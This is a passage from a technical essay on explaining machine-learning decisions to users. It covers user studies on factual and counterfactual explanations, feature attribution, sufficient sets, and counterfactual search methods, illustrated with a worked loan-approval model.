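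### Testing the rule directly

*'That's (not) the output I expected!'* reports a direct test of the two-part rule. The 181 participants saw texts that a classifier had categorized, each with an explanation that was either factual or "counterfactual" in the paper's contrastive sense. The measures included how well participants understood the system and how satisfying and complete they found the explanations.

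Factual explanations worked well when the output matched the user's expectations. When it didn't, neither factual nor counterfactual explanations seemed appropriate, although there were signs that the counterfactual ones contained some of what people needed. So knowing the user's expectation helps a system decide when to give a factual explanation, but isn't enough to decide how to explain an unexpected output.

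In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) therefore asked people what explanation they wanted. Participants again saw scenarios with a text classifier. One group chose among a factual explanation, a counterfactual one, a hybrid of the two, other information and no explanation. Another group, of 55 people, answered in their own words.

When the output matched expectations, most people wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted a factual one. This changes the first part of the rule. The earlier experiment showed that factual explanations suit people who expected the output, but it gave everyone an explanation, so it couldn't show that most of these people would have preferred none.

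When the output didn't match expectations, no single kind of explanation stood out. The most common request was for a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system works. This wasn't on the list, so people in the multiple-choice group who wanted it presumably had to choose "other information". This may partly explain why preferences depended on whether people chose from a list or wrote freely, a difference reported in a summary of Riveiro and Thill.

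The second experiment by Maruf and colleagues had different results for people who expected the output. Its 89 participants each took the role of three patients and saw a decision tree's prediction of whether the patient had a high or low risk of coronary heart disease. After reading the tree's path, they had to pick at least three of six follow-up questions to help with the goal of understanding, changing or keeping the prediction.

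One of the patients was an overweight 57-year-old man at high risk. If a participant asked what would change this prediction, the system replied that either lowering his total cholesterol from "high" or improving his HDL cholesterol from "borderline" to "optimal" would be enough.

This question ranked first among people trying to understand or change a prediction, and second among those trying to keep one. Participants had correctly guessed the prediction in 87% of cases, so people who expect an output can still be curious about alternatives, at least once they know the deciding factors. However, participants had to choose three questions whether or not they wanted to know more, so the result doesn't contradict Riveiro and Thill's finding that most people who expected the output would choose no explanation. Each goal was also paired with a different patient, which may explain some of the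 differences between goals.

### Why counterfactuals may have failed

The rule's second part may have failed because counterfactual explanations are hard to read. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) provides some evidence for this from automated homes and offices. Its system takes the foil from Herbold and colleagues' method and looks for the smallest change that would have produced it. It discards changes outside the user's control when it can find others, then ranks the rest, giving priority to fewer changes, recent events, small side effects, and changes that undo something unusual.

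In one study, 17 people saw six scenes in which a device did something confusing. For each scene, they ranked three options on slips of paper: a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation. In one scene, the lights were at 70% brightness. The causal explanation was that only one person was in the room, and the counterfactual was that the lights would be at 100% if a device were connected to the projector.

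Neither causal nor counterfactual explanations ranked highest overall, and "no explanation" generally came last. On a five-point scale, people rated the language of the causal explanations at 4.24 and that of the counterfactuals at 2.94, but they rated the content about equally (3.53 for causal and 3.65 for counterfactual). Some of the wording was awkward, such as the statement that the blinds would have come all the way down "if the plant lights were not off".

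Preferences also depended on the situation. People tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what had happened, especially if they could act on the suggestion. All six scenes were meant to be confusing, so the study is mainly about the second part of the rule. It suggests that a counterfactual is the right response to some surprises but not all. The study had 17 participants, recruited through personal contacts, so the details could easily change in a larger study.

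Another example from Trapp and colleagues shows that an explanation can be clear without being helpful. Alice walks into the living room in the evening, wanting it dark, and is surprised to find the lamp on. The lamp comes on after 5 p.m. and after sunset, and she can't change either condition. The system therefore tells her that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. This targeted counterfactual is valid and easy to understand, but Alice can't act on it while staying in the room.

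Awkward wording is unlikely to be the main reason for the result with the text classifier. In the follow-up, some people described what they wanted in their own words, so they had no clumsy sentence to object to, and counterfactuals still weren't the favourite.

An unexpected output may be wrong. Riveiro's two hypotheses are that factual explanations should suit correct predictions and that counterfactuals containing the expected foil should suit incorrect ones. The experiment therefore treated an unexpected output as a mistake by the system. Suppose a classifier labels a football report as politics because it mentions a minister in the crowd. The label may well have been "sport" without the minister, but the reader mostly learns from this that the classifier performs poorly, and no explanation would make its choice look reasonable.

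The childcare study was different because the tree was right on 93% of its test cases and participants knew its overall accuracy. When they disagreed with it, they were probably often wrong, and the explanation could show them a combination of features they had misjudged. This might be why explanations that addressed the unexpected output did better there. But the explanations also differed between the studies, since Maruf and colleagues always included the tree's path as well as the contrast. A better test would separate expectation from correctness by including some people who expected the wrong output and others who were surprised by a genuine error, and would give both groups the same kinds of explanation.

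People may also have wanted to know how the system worked before hearing about one of its decisions. Someone who doesn't know how a text classifier uses words learns little from being told that removing one word would change the label, because they might not know whether the word always matters or only in this text. Riveiro suggests that a mechanistic explanation could come first, followed by counterfactuals once people have learned the basics. This fits the requests in the follow-up, and it would mean that short experiments with new users underestimate how useful counterfactuals are. Testing this would require a longer study of people who use the same system for weeks.

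Wrong outputs and users' wish to know how the system works seem more likely than wording to explain the result. The two may be connected, because a user who sees an obvious mistake has good reason to ask how the system works. They need to know whether it will repeat the mistake.

### When surprise makes people want an explanation

Research on robots also suggests that people want explanations mainly when something out of the ordinary happens. *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024) describes a preregistered study in which 186 people watched 16 videos of robots in seven kinds of situation, including successful interactions, errors and things the robot couldn't do. Participants then rated possible responses, such as apologies, requests for help and explanations of why the robot had acted as it did. Such explanations were among the two most popular responses in every situation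 except when the robot had behaved normally and succeeded.

In these videos, surprise and failure often went together. An experiment with a fictitious dating site partly separates them, because a site can surprise its users by doing better than it promised. The site told 227 single people that it normally found five "top picks", then showed them two, five or ten, with a detailed explanation, a brief one or none.

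According to the abstract of *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (2026), detailed explanations improved trust and perceived understanding when people got more or fewer matches than expected, while concise ones worked better when people got the five they expected. Penn State's *To explain or not?*, a news article about the same study, says that people who got five trusted the system without an explanation, and that a simple explanation was enough for those who got ten. The accounts disagree about people who got more matches than expected, but both suggest that people need the least explanation when they get what they expected. However, the site itself set the expectation, which concerned the number of matches rather than a particular output.

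Explanations that people don't need also have drawbacks, which according to Riveiro include extra mental effort, information overload and lost time. People may not read the explanations anyway. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) ran an online study of decision support, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, and were surprised by how little time many participants spent on the explanations. If every output comes with an explanation, people may get used to skipping them, including the few that would have changed their minds.

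But leaving out the explanation whenever the user agrees with the model is risky, because both may be wrong. A loan officer could misread an application and decide to approve it, and a model with the same wrong information could recommend approval too. Nothing would then prompt the officer to look again. A short list of deciding factors might reveal the mistake, even if most officers say they don't want one.

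### A decision procedure

The procedure below fits this evidence, although none of these studies tested it as a whole. It is for people who judge a model's outputs, like the loan officer, not for applicants.

1. **Find out what the user expected.** Use their own answer if they gave one. Treat a conflict calculated from the data as a guess, because such conflicts are far more common than real disagreements.
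2. **If the output matches, give no explanation by default.** Let the user open a list of the deciding factors. If mistakes are costly, show a short list anyway, since agreement doesn't prove that the output is right.
3. **If the output matches but the user gave a reason that made no difference, say so in one sentence.** People don't seem to prefer this information, so the case for including it is that it may prevent a later mistake.
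4. **If the output doesn't match and the foil is known, give the main reason first and then a targeted counterfactual.** Put the counterfactual first if the user wants to change the outcome and can act on it. Leave it out if they are in a hurry.
5. **If the user seems surprised but the foil is unknown, ask what they expected.** If asking isn't practical, give the main reason without guessing at a foil.
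6. **After any surprise, offer a short account of how the model works.** New users will probably need this most.

If the officer expected the first applicant to get the loan, the system would first explain that the debt ratio and the missed payment outweighed the income. It would then explain that the model would have approved the application at a debt ratio of 27 instead of 40, and offer a page showing how much each of the three numbers counts. If the officer expected the decline, the system would show only the word "decline" and a button for the reasons.

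## When output and expectation agree: showing the deciding factors

An officer who expected a decline and gets one may still press the button to see the reasons. The screen could show how much each input raised or lowered the score, or which inputs were enough to determine the decision regardless of the other inputs' values. These two explanations can pick out different inputs.

Applicant B has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 55 and three missed payments. The score is −0.5 − 2.5 − 2.4 + 1 = −4.4, so the model declines, as most officers would expect.

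### How much each input contributed

Feature attribution gives each feature a number for how far it moved the output from that of a baseline case chosen for comparison. For example, a baseline applicant with an income of 50, a debt ratio of 30 and no missed payments scores 1, and B scores 5.4 less. Income contributes −0.5 to that difference, the debt ratio −2.5 and the missed payments −2.4.

The split is obvious here because the loan model just adds up its inputs, but it is less obvious when inputs interact. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use a sickness score that is 5 for someone with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for someone with both, and 0 for someone with neither. If a healthy person gets the fever first, the fever raises the score by 5 and the cough then lowers it by 3. In the other order, the cough raises it by 5 and the fever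 lowers it by 3. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a feature's effect over all possible orders. In this example, each symptom gets 1, and together they add up to the score of 2.

The general formula for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features other than i. v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set of one feature and 1/3 for the set of two features. B's debt ratio lowers the score by 2.5 in all four cases, so its average effect is −2.5.

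Lundberg and Lee call their version of this SHAP. They proved that it is the only way of dividing up an output that has these three properties: the numbers add up to the output, missing features get zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

The choice of baseline can change whether a factor counts for or against an applicant. Suppose the bank compares B with a typical declined applicant who has an income of 30, a debt ratio of 45 and two missed payments, and scores −3.1. The contributions are now +0.5, −1.0 and −0.8, so B's income counts in B's favour. Both sets of numbers are correct. The first explains why B scored lower than someone who barely qualified for approval, and the second why B scored lower than other people the bank turned down. The baseline is in effect an unstated foil, and an officer who doesn't know which one the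 system used could easily misread the sign. SHAP usually averages over many past cases instead of using a single baseline.

An older method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum that matches the model's outputs near the original, with the sum's weights serving as the explanation. Lundberg and Lee showed that one way of weighting the copies makes the fitted weights equal Shapley values. LIME weights the copies by a rule of thumb, so its explanation may not add up to the model's output.

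### Which inputs were enough

B's debt ratio and missed payments have almost the same attribution, which might suggest that they played the same part in the decision. To check, hold some of B's inputs fixed and let the others take the best values the model allows:

| Held at B's values | Best possible score | Always a decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio, missed payments | −1.4 | Yes |
| Income, debt ratio | −2.0 | Yes |
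| Income, missed payments | 1.1 | No |
| Debt ratio | 1.0 | No |
| Missed payments | 4.1 | No |
| Income | 3.5 | No |

B therefore has two sufficient sets, {debt ratio, missed payments} and {income, debt ratio}. The debt ratio was enough for a decline when combined with either the missed payments or the income. The missed payments weren't needed, despite their attribution of −2.4, because the income could replace them, even with an attribution of only −0.5.

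The same table gives the change sets, which are {debt ratio} and {income, missed payments}. Holding the income and missed payments fixed doesn't guarantee a decline, so changing the debt ratio alone can alter the output. At a debt ratio of 11 or below, the model would refer B to a person. Changing only the income or only the missed payments can't alter the output, but changing both can.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that each kind of set determines the other. Every change set is a smallest set that shares at least one feature with every sufficient set, and vice versa. For B, {debt ratio} is a change set because both sufficient sets contain the debt ratio, and {income, missed payments} is one because it includes one feature from each.

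If a change leaves some sufficient set unchanged, that set fixes the output, so a change that alters the output must include at least one feature from every sufficient set. Conversely, if a group of features includes at least one from every sufficient set, the features outside the group contain no complete sufficient set. They can't fix the output by themselves, so some change within the group will alter it.

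A feature that can change the output on its own therefore belongs to every sufficient set. For the first applicant, who scored −0.3, a change to any one of the three inputs could turn the decline into a referral, so the only sufficient set is all three inputs. Close decisions have short counterfactuals and long factual explanations, while clear-cut decisions tend to have the reverse. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature is in some sufficient set exactly when it is in some change set, so a feature in neither kind of set plays no part in the decision.

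The proof covers changes to any other output, but Ignatiev and colleagues point out that it doesn't extend to a particular foil. An officer who expected the first applicant to get approval can't use the sufficient sets to work out which changes would lead to approval, unless the system treats "decline" and "refer" as one output, "not approve".

Sufficient sets also depend on which values the other inputs are allowed to take, a choice that users may not see. If incomes could reach 128 thousand instead of 100 thousand, someone with B's debts and missed payments could get a referral, so {debt ratio, missed payments} would no longer be sufficient.

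### Anchors: enough in nearly all cases

A guarantee that covers every possible input can be too strict to be useful. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, accept a rule if the output stays the same in nearly all cases where the rule applies. A rule A is an anchor for the input x if x satisfies it and

P( f(x′) = f(x) | x′ satisfies A ) ≥ τ

where f is the model, x′ is a randomly altered version of x, and τ is a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The probability on the left is the rule's precision. Its coverage is the share of altered inputs that satisfy it, and among rules that are precise enough, the method prefers those with the widest coverage. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, sampling altered inputs to estimate which condition helps most.

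For B, suppose the altered applications have incomes and missed payments spread evenly over 20 to 100 and 0 to 5. With a debt ratio of 55, an applicant avoids a decline only with a clean record and an income of at least 80, or with one missed payment and an income of at least 96. Only 5% of these applications qualify, so "the debt ratio is 55" has a precision of 95%, just enough to be an anchor, although the debt ratio alone is not a sufficient set. If all the applicants had clean records, the precision would be only 75%, so an anchor's reliability depends on which inputs are assumed to be likely.

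Anchors show more clearly than LIME when an explanation applies to another case. LIME might show that "not" pushed "This movie is not bad" towards a positive rating, and a reader could wrongly apply this to "not good". The anchor contains both "not" and "bad", so it clearly doesn't apply to "not good". Ribeiro and colleagues warn that anchors for borderline cases may be longer, which fits the first applicant's sufficient set.

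### What exact answers cost

Exact Shapley values depend on every subset of the features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. A simple formula gives the values for a weighted sum like the loan model, and many tree-based models have fast methods. But *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proved that computing them exactly is intractable for neural networks, even with a single fixed baseline.

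*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on neural networks trained on tabular data. A standard program that checks every subset of features ran out of memory beyond about a million subsets, the number for 20 features. The paper's method calculates upper and lower limits for groups of subsets at once. It found exact values for up to 2²⁵ subsets in about five minutes. For a dataset with 2⁶⁰ subsets, it took 13 seconds to narrow each value to within 10% of the network's output. Most people use sampling estimates instead, which are usually faster, but a single run doesn't show how large its error is.

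To confirm that a set is sufficient, a program must prove that no combination of the other inputs changes the output. For neural networks, such proofs are NP-complete, according to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), so no known method stays fast as the network grows. The proofs are manageable for collections of small decision trees. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every sufficient set and change set for each case in six datasets, averaging 0.1 to 17 seconds per case depending on the dataset. The slowest was the German credit dataset, where the average case had 59 sufficient sets, far too many to show an officer.

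*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a small image classifier with 32-by-32-pixel inputs. Exact methods timed out or ran out of memory. An approximate search took about 32 minutes per image on average and left more than half of the pixels in the explanation. Its guarantee covers only changes to the other pixels of at most 2/255 of the brightness range. Networks in everyday use are far larger, so exact sufficient sets are infeasible to compute for them.

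### Absences and "even if"

An output can also depend on what is absent from the input. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. The symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. The paper borrows the terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" from medicine and criminology. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself to produce the output, and a pertinent negative is something that must stay absent. For a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative might be a short line at the top that would turn it into a 5.

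In the loan model, an applicant with an income of 60, a debt ratio of 30 and no missed payments scores 1.5 and gets approved. One missed payment would lower the score to 0.7 and change the outcome to a referral, so the absence of missed payments is a pertinent negative.

To find a pertinent negative for an input x₀, the method looks for the addition δ that minimises

c · L(x₀ + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

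L gets smaller as the model favours a different output more strongly. The next two terms keep the addition small and limited to a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce realistic inputs, and the last term is large when the autoencoder reproduces the altered input badly. The constants c, β and γ set how much each part counts. For a pertinent positive, the method searches the input for a small part that keeps the output the same when the rest is left blank. This is a weaker condition than for a sufficient set, which must keep the output the same whatever values the rest takes.

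*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual. If so, a counterfactual can support an expected output as well as explain an unexpected one. For example, an officer who expected approval can see that the clean payment record mattered from the explanation "The model approved this application, but would have referred it with one missed payment."

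A semifactual is a change to the input that leaves the output the same. For example, even if B's income were 100, the score would be −1.4 and the model would still decline. This example makes the sufficient set {debt ratio, missed payments} concrete. The loan model would also decline B at every lower income, because raising income never lowers the score. In a model without that property, one example wouldn't show what happens at other incomes.

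Two semifactuals can also mislead when read together. The model would decline B even with an income of 100, and even with a clean record. With both changes, B would score exactly 1 and be approved, so an officer who concluded that neither factor matters would be wrong. Boumazouza and colleagues face the same problem when they decide which pixels to leave out of an explanation, because two features can each be irrelevant alone but critical together.

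*Alterfactual Explanations* presents the alterfactual, which changes only features that the model ignores, and changes them as much as possible. The loan model uses all three of its inputs, so suppose the form also asks for a postcode, which the model ignores. An alterfactual would give B a postcode at the other end of the country and show that the score is still −4.4. This might reassure an officer who worries that the bank treats some neighbourhoods unfairly, but it rules out only an effect of the postcode itself, not of other inputs that vary with it.

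### Agreeing for different reasons

Suppose the officer expected B to be declined because of the missed payments. The system can show either sufficient set, and the officer will probably find {debt ratio, missed payments} more convincing because it includes the reason they expected. That explanation is true, but it would strengthen their mistaken belief that B would have been approved without the missed payments.

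Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, argue that intuitiveness is the wrong goal for explanations. They object to papers that present images in which a method highlights the parts of an object a person would look at, as if this showed that the method works. Researchers who choose methods this way fit them to human intuition, and the results may no longer describe the model. Freiesleben and König separate explanations, which give the actual reasons for a decision, from justifications, which give good reasons for it. The two can coincide, but a system that sees only a single output of the model can still produce a good justification. They argue that explanations should help people decide whether to trust a model and shouldn't be designed to make people trust it. They accept that people often justify their own actions without knowing the real causes, but don't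 think this excuses lower standards for machines.

One objection is that an explanation is no use to someone who can't follow it. A full list of 59 sufficient sets would be faithful, but no loan officer would read it. Freiesleben and König allow for this objection by separating the conceptual question of what counts as an explanation from the question of which explanation suits a particular person, which calls for studies with people. Ribeiro and colleagues account for both faithfulness and clarity by saying that people understand a model if they can correctly predict what it will do. An explanation fails this test if people can't follow it, or if they like it but it leads them to wrong predictions.

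Lundberg and Lee used human intuition as evidence for SHAP, but in a more defensible way. They told people how a simple score worked and asked them to divide the credit among its inputs. SHAP matched their answers better than LIME did. Because these people knew the rule, they were judging how to share credit, not guessing what a model does.

Explanations can also become more faithful and more intuitive together. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models edited texts to try to change their own predictions. Larger models' edits succeeded more often and also overlapped more with the reasons people gave. But this trend across models doesn't show that the more intuitive of two explanations for the same output is the more faithful one.

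The reply seems right that intuition can reasonably guide an explanation's length and wording, but wrong to let it guide the content. Choosing among true explanations by how well they fit the user's beliefs misled B's officer. A better rule is to start with whatever is in every sufficient set, here the debt ratio, and then mention that adding either of the other two inputs was enough to produce the decision.

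### Checking the user's reason

The system can also test the officer's reason directly, if it knows it. It changes only that input, over its whole range, and sees whether the output ever changes. If the output stays the same, it checks whether the input is in any sufficient set. The result for B depends on the officer's reason:

| Officer's reason | Can changing it alone alter the output? | In a sufficient set? | What to tell the officer |
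|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | Yes | Yes | A low enough debt ratio would have changed the decision |
| Missed payments | No | Yes | The model counts them, but would have declined B with a clean record too |
| Postcode | No | No | The model doesn't use it |

This check works only for reasons the user thinks of, and a model may rely on something nobody would suggest. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones, and it was right about 80% of the time on new images. A person who called an image fake because of its odd strokes would often have agreed with it. The classifier's built-in importance scores and SHAP both highlighted pixels all over the image, which did little to explain its decisions. Ignatiev and colleagues then listed the change sets that contained a single pixel, and many of these pixels were at the edge of the image,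 far from the digit. The program that made the fake digits sometimes left a few grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to detect them.

Anchors can expose similar problems. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested, Ribeiro and colleagues found an anchor that included being male and black as well as having one to five previous offences. Someone who expected a rearrest because of the previous offences would agree with the output, but the anchor would show them that it didn't depend only on those offences. For images, conditions on single pixels are hard to interpret, so *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) builds both kinds of set from concepts such as "harbour".

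Freiesleben and König warn that many methods test models on unrealistic inputs, where a model's behaviour may be a poor guide to how it handles real ones. An image with a single altered pixel could be unrealistic in this way, but the fake images did contain grey edge pixels, so the weakness was real. Preferring realistic changes, the usual remedy, might even have hidden it. Dhurandhar and colleagues use an autoencoder term partly to make explanations match human intuition, and an autoencoder trained on clean digits would probably penalise a stray grey pixel at the edge.

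## When they conflict: finding the smallest change that gives the expected output

Applicant A has an income of 60, a debt ratio of 38 and one missed payment. The score is 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 1 = −0.1, so the model declines, but the officer expected it to approve. The two-part rule therefore calls for a targeted counterfactual.

Many definitions of a counterfactual don't require the expected output. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou, 2025) describes it as the closest input for which the model gives any other output. For A, that could be an income of 62, which only changes the decline to a referral. This would make the case look closer to approval than it was, since a referral takes just 0.1 more points and an approval takes 1.1.

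The targeted version of the problem is:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y*

Here x is the actual application, x′ is the changed one, d is the distance between them, f is the model and y* is the output the officer expected. Models with several possible outputs usually score each one and return the one with the highest score. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the expected output's score to beat every other score by at least a small margin ε, which rules out ties.

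### Trading distance against the target

Wachter and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty, so that a standard optimiser can handle it. They look for the x′ that minimises

λ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, f(x′) is the model's score and y′ is the target score, which is 1 for approval. The squared term is zero when the score equals the target and grows with the gap between them. The distance d keeps the change small, and λ sets how much weight the squared term gets relative to the distance. The method solves the problem for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

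Suppose that d counts 20 thousand of income as one unit and that only A's income changes. One unit of distance then adds exactly one point to the score. With λ = 1, the best income is 72, which scores 0.5. With λ = 10 it is 81, which scores 0.95, and with λ = 100 it is 81.9, which scores 0.995. These incomes approach 82 but never reach it, because near the target a small reduction in distance outweighs the resulting increase in the squared miss. All three incomes lead to a referral. A system can avoid this by setting the target score slightly above 1, and it should always run the model on the changed application before showing it.

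A single target score is also a poor fit for some expectations. An officer who expected a referral would accept any score from 0 to just below 1. If the system aimed for 0.5, it would report an income of about 72, even though 62 is enough.

### What counts as small

An extra thousand of income and an extra missed payment are not equally large changes, so d needs a scale for each feature. Wachter and colleagues suggest

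d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features. MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how far a typical case lies from the middle value of that feature. A change therefore costs less if the feature varies a lot among past cases.

Suppose the scales are 20 for income, 9 for the debt ratio and 1 for missed payments. The table shows five ways for A to reach a score of exactly 1. It also gives the size of each overall change if the income scale is 15 instead, and if the system uses straight-line distance, which squares the scaled changes, adds them up and takes the square root.

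| Change to A's application | Cost, income scale 20 | Cost, income scale 15 | Straight-line cost, income scale 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 82 | **1.10** | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Debt ratio 27 | 1.22 | **1.22** | 1.22 |
| No missed payment, income 66 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.04 |
| No missed payment, debt ratio 35 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| Income 72, debt ratio 33 | 1.16 | 1.36 | **0.82** |

The smallest change is different in each column, although the model and the applicant are the same. Income and debt ratio tie at an income scale of 18. The bank could change the explanation just by calculating its scales from this year's applicants instead of last year's.

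Wachter and colleagues' distance adds up the separate changes, which favours short explanations. With the first set of scales, one unit of distance gains 1.0 points through income, 0.9 through the debt ratio and 0.8 through missed payments. The smallest change therefore alters only income, and would include another feature only if income reached its limit. Straight-line distance penalises one large change more than several small ones, so it spreads the change over several features. If the solver treats missed payments as a continuous number, the straight-line answer includes 0.64 of a missed payment.

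Wachter and colleagues ran into both problems with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, using unscaled squared straight-line distance gave a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Scaling the features changed these to 3.5 and 33.1. The formula above left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 32.4. The search also produced fractional values for race, which is coded as 0 or 1 in the data, so they ran it once with race fixed at each value and kept the closer result.

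Dividing by the MAD fails if more than half of past applicants never missed a payment, because the MAD for missed payments is then zero. Someone must then choose the scale by hand, as with the 1 used here. No calculation can determine what an officer would regard as a small change, so the bank should at least fix the scales before it sees the case and tell the officer what they are.

### Choosing a solver

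The right solver depends mostly on the type of model. For neural networks and other models whose scores change smoothly, the usual choice is gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change to the input that most reduces the penalty. It may stop at a local minimum, where every small step increases the penalty but a better answer exists further away, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. For large networks, guaranteeing that the result is the smallest change is mostly infeasible, for the same reason that finding exact sufficient sets is.

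For a weighted sum like the loan model, comparing points gained per unit of cost is enough unless features have limits or must take whole values. Integer programming handles those cases. It expresses the problem as linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, then finds an optimal solution. Chris Russell, one of Wachter's co-authors, proposed such a method in 2019. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) notes that the penalty approach had stability problems. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) describes similar formulations for support vector machines, rule lists and decision trees.

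Gradient descent doesn't work on random forests and boosted trees, which combine the results of many decision trees. Their scores change in jumps, so a small change to an input usually leaves the score the same and doesn't show which direction to move. But the jumps also make an exact search possible. If a forest tests income only at 50, 65 and 80, it treats incomes of 66 and 79 alike, so a solver has only four ranges of income to consider.

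*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) uses integer programming to find the smallest change. Khouna, Emine and colleagues use constraint programming, which works directly with lists of allowed values and removes those that can't be part of a solution. Their solver chooses one range for each feature. The ranges determine which endpoint the application reaches in each tree, and the endpoints' scores add up to a total for each output. The solver looks for the ranges that require the smallest change while making the expected output's total exceed the others by the margin.

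They tested this on ten datasets, using forests of 100 trees, each at most five questions deep. When the trees contributed scores, the median time to find the best answer and prove it optimal ranged from 1.4 to 12 seconds, depending on the dataset. Parmentier and Vidal's program took 6 to 62 seconds. Much of that was setup time, and the two methods were about equally fast without it, so integer programming remains reasonable if a system can reuse the setup for many applicants. When each tree counted as one vote, a MaxSAT logic solver was usually fastest.

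Proof matters because faster methods without guarantees regularly suggest changes more than ten times as large as necessary, according to Khouna and colleagues. An officer who sees such a change will think the model rated the applicant much lower than it did.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, find exact answers for forests much faster by doing most of the computation in advance. They divide the input space into boxes where the forest's output is constant, then index the boxes separately for each output. When the officer enters "approve", the system searches the index for approvals, skipping any group of boxes that couldn't contain a closer box than the nearest found so far. It then moves the application to the closest edge of the nearest box. With 100 trees of the same depth, this took a fraction of a second.

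This seems to be the best fit for the two-part rule, since the system receives the target only when the officer answers, and few officers would wait a minute for each explanation. But the bank has to repeat the preparation whenever it retrains the model. The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the depth of the trees, and the largest of the five test datasets had only 23 features.

If the system can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs, it has to search by trial and error. A simple method returns the closest past case that received the expected output. That case is realistic, but it usually differs from the applicant's in many ways. Genetic search keeps a pool of changed inputs, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) tested 13 methods and found that only GeCo, a genetic search, reliably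 respected flexible constraints without making unnecessary changes.

However, in a larger comparison of ten methods on 40 datasets, *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) reports that GeCo's explanations changed about 74% of the features, the most of any method. The paper counts any difference as a change, including one case where GeCo altered a census weight from 195,693 to 195,695. This counting rule and different settings may explain part of the conflict, but the census example shows why a system should try undoing each change before it displays the result.

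### Keeping the changed input realistic

A valid counterfactual can describe an applicant who would never exist. Applicant B has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 55 and three missed payments. If only the debt ratio changed, it would have to fall to 1 for B to be approved. An officer learns little from this except that B was far from approval.

An isolation forest can exclude such cases. It repeatedly splits the data at random and treats points that end up alone after few splits as outliers. Parmentier and Vidal showed how to build this test into an exact search. When Khouna, Emine and colleagues searched without the test, between 18% and 96% of the closest counterfactuals passed it anyway, depending on the dataset. Including the test guaranteed that all of them passed, but raised the median search time to between 9 and 43 seconds.

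Another option is to change the model. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes a way to train models to produce more realistic counterfactuals. The method reduced a measure of how unrealistic they were by about 10% on three real tabular datasets, but didn't change it significantly on two others. Gains were much larger on some artificial data. A 10% improvement probably wouldn't justify replacing a bank's working model, though it might be worth having in the next one.

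Whether to exclude features that people can't change depends on who is asking. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues argue that advice should be realistic and possible to follow, while someone trying to understand a model needs only realistic changes. In their example, one counterfactual raises an applicant's income by $10,000, and another raises it by $1,000 and changes the applicant's gender. The applicant can't act on the second, but it reveals a possible bias that a system restricted to actionable changes would miss. Similarly, "No missed payment and a debt ratio of 35" is a good explanation of A's decline for the officer, even though A can't go back and make the payment.

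### When one change causes another

Most methods change features separately, although many features depend on each other. At a debt ratio of 38, A currently repays 22.8 thousand a year. An income of 82 with the same ratio would mean repayments of about 31 thousand, so the counterfactual adds debt as well as income. If the repayments stay the same, the ratio falls as income rises, and an income of 71 is enough for approval. A then needs a rise of 11 thousand, half of what the simple calculation gives.

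Wachter and colleagues chose not to model such links, partly because counterfactuals can help people spot errors in their data, and an error in one entry needn't affect another. If a clerk mistyped A's income and the debt ratio came separately from a credit agency, it is right to change only the income. They also think that an accurate causal model is very hard to build and to explain to the public. This is a fair defence for checking an application but a poor one for advising an applicant, who would change their real income and not the entry on the form.

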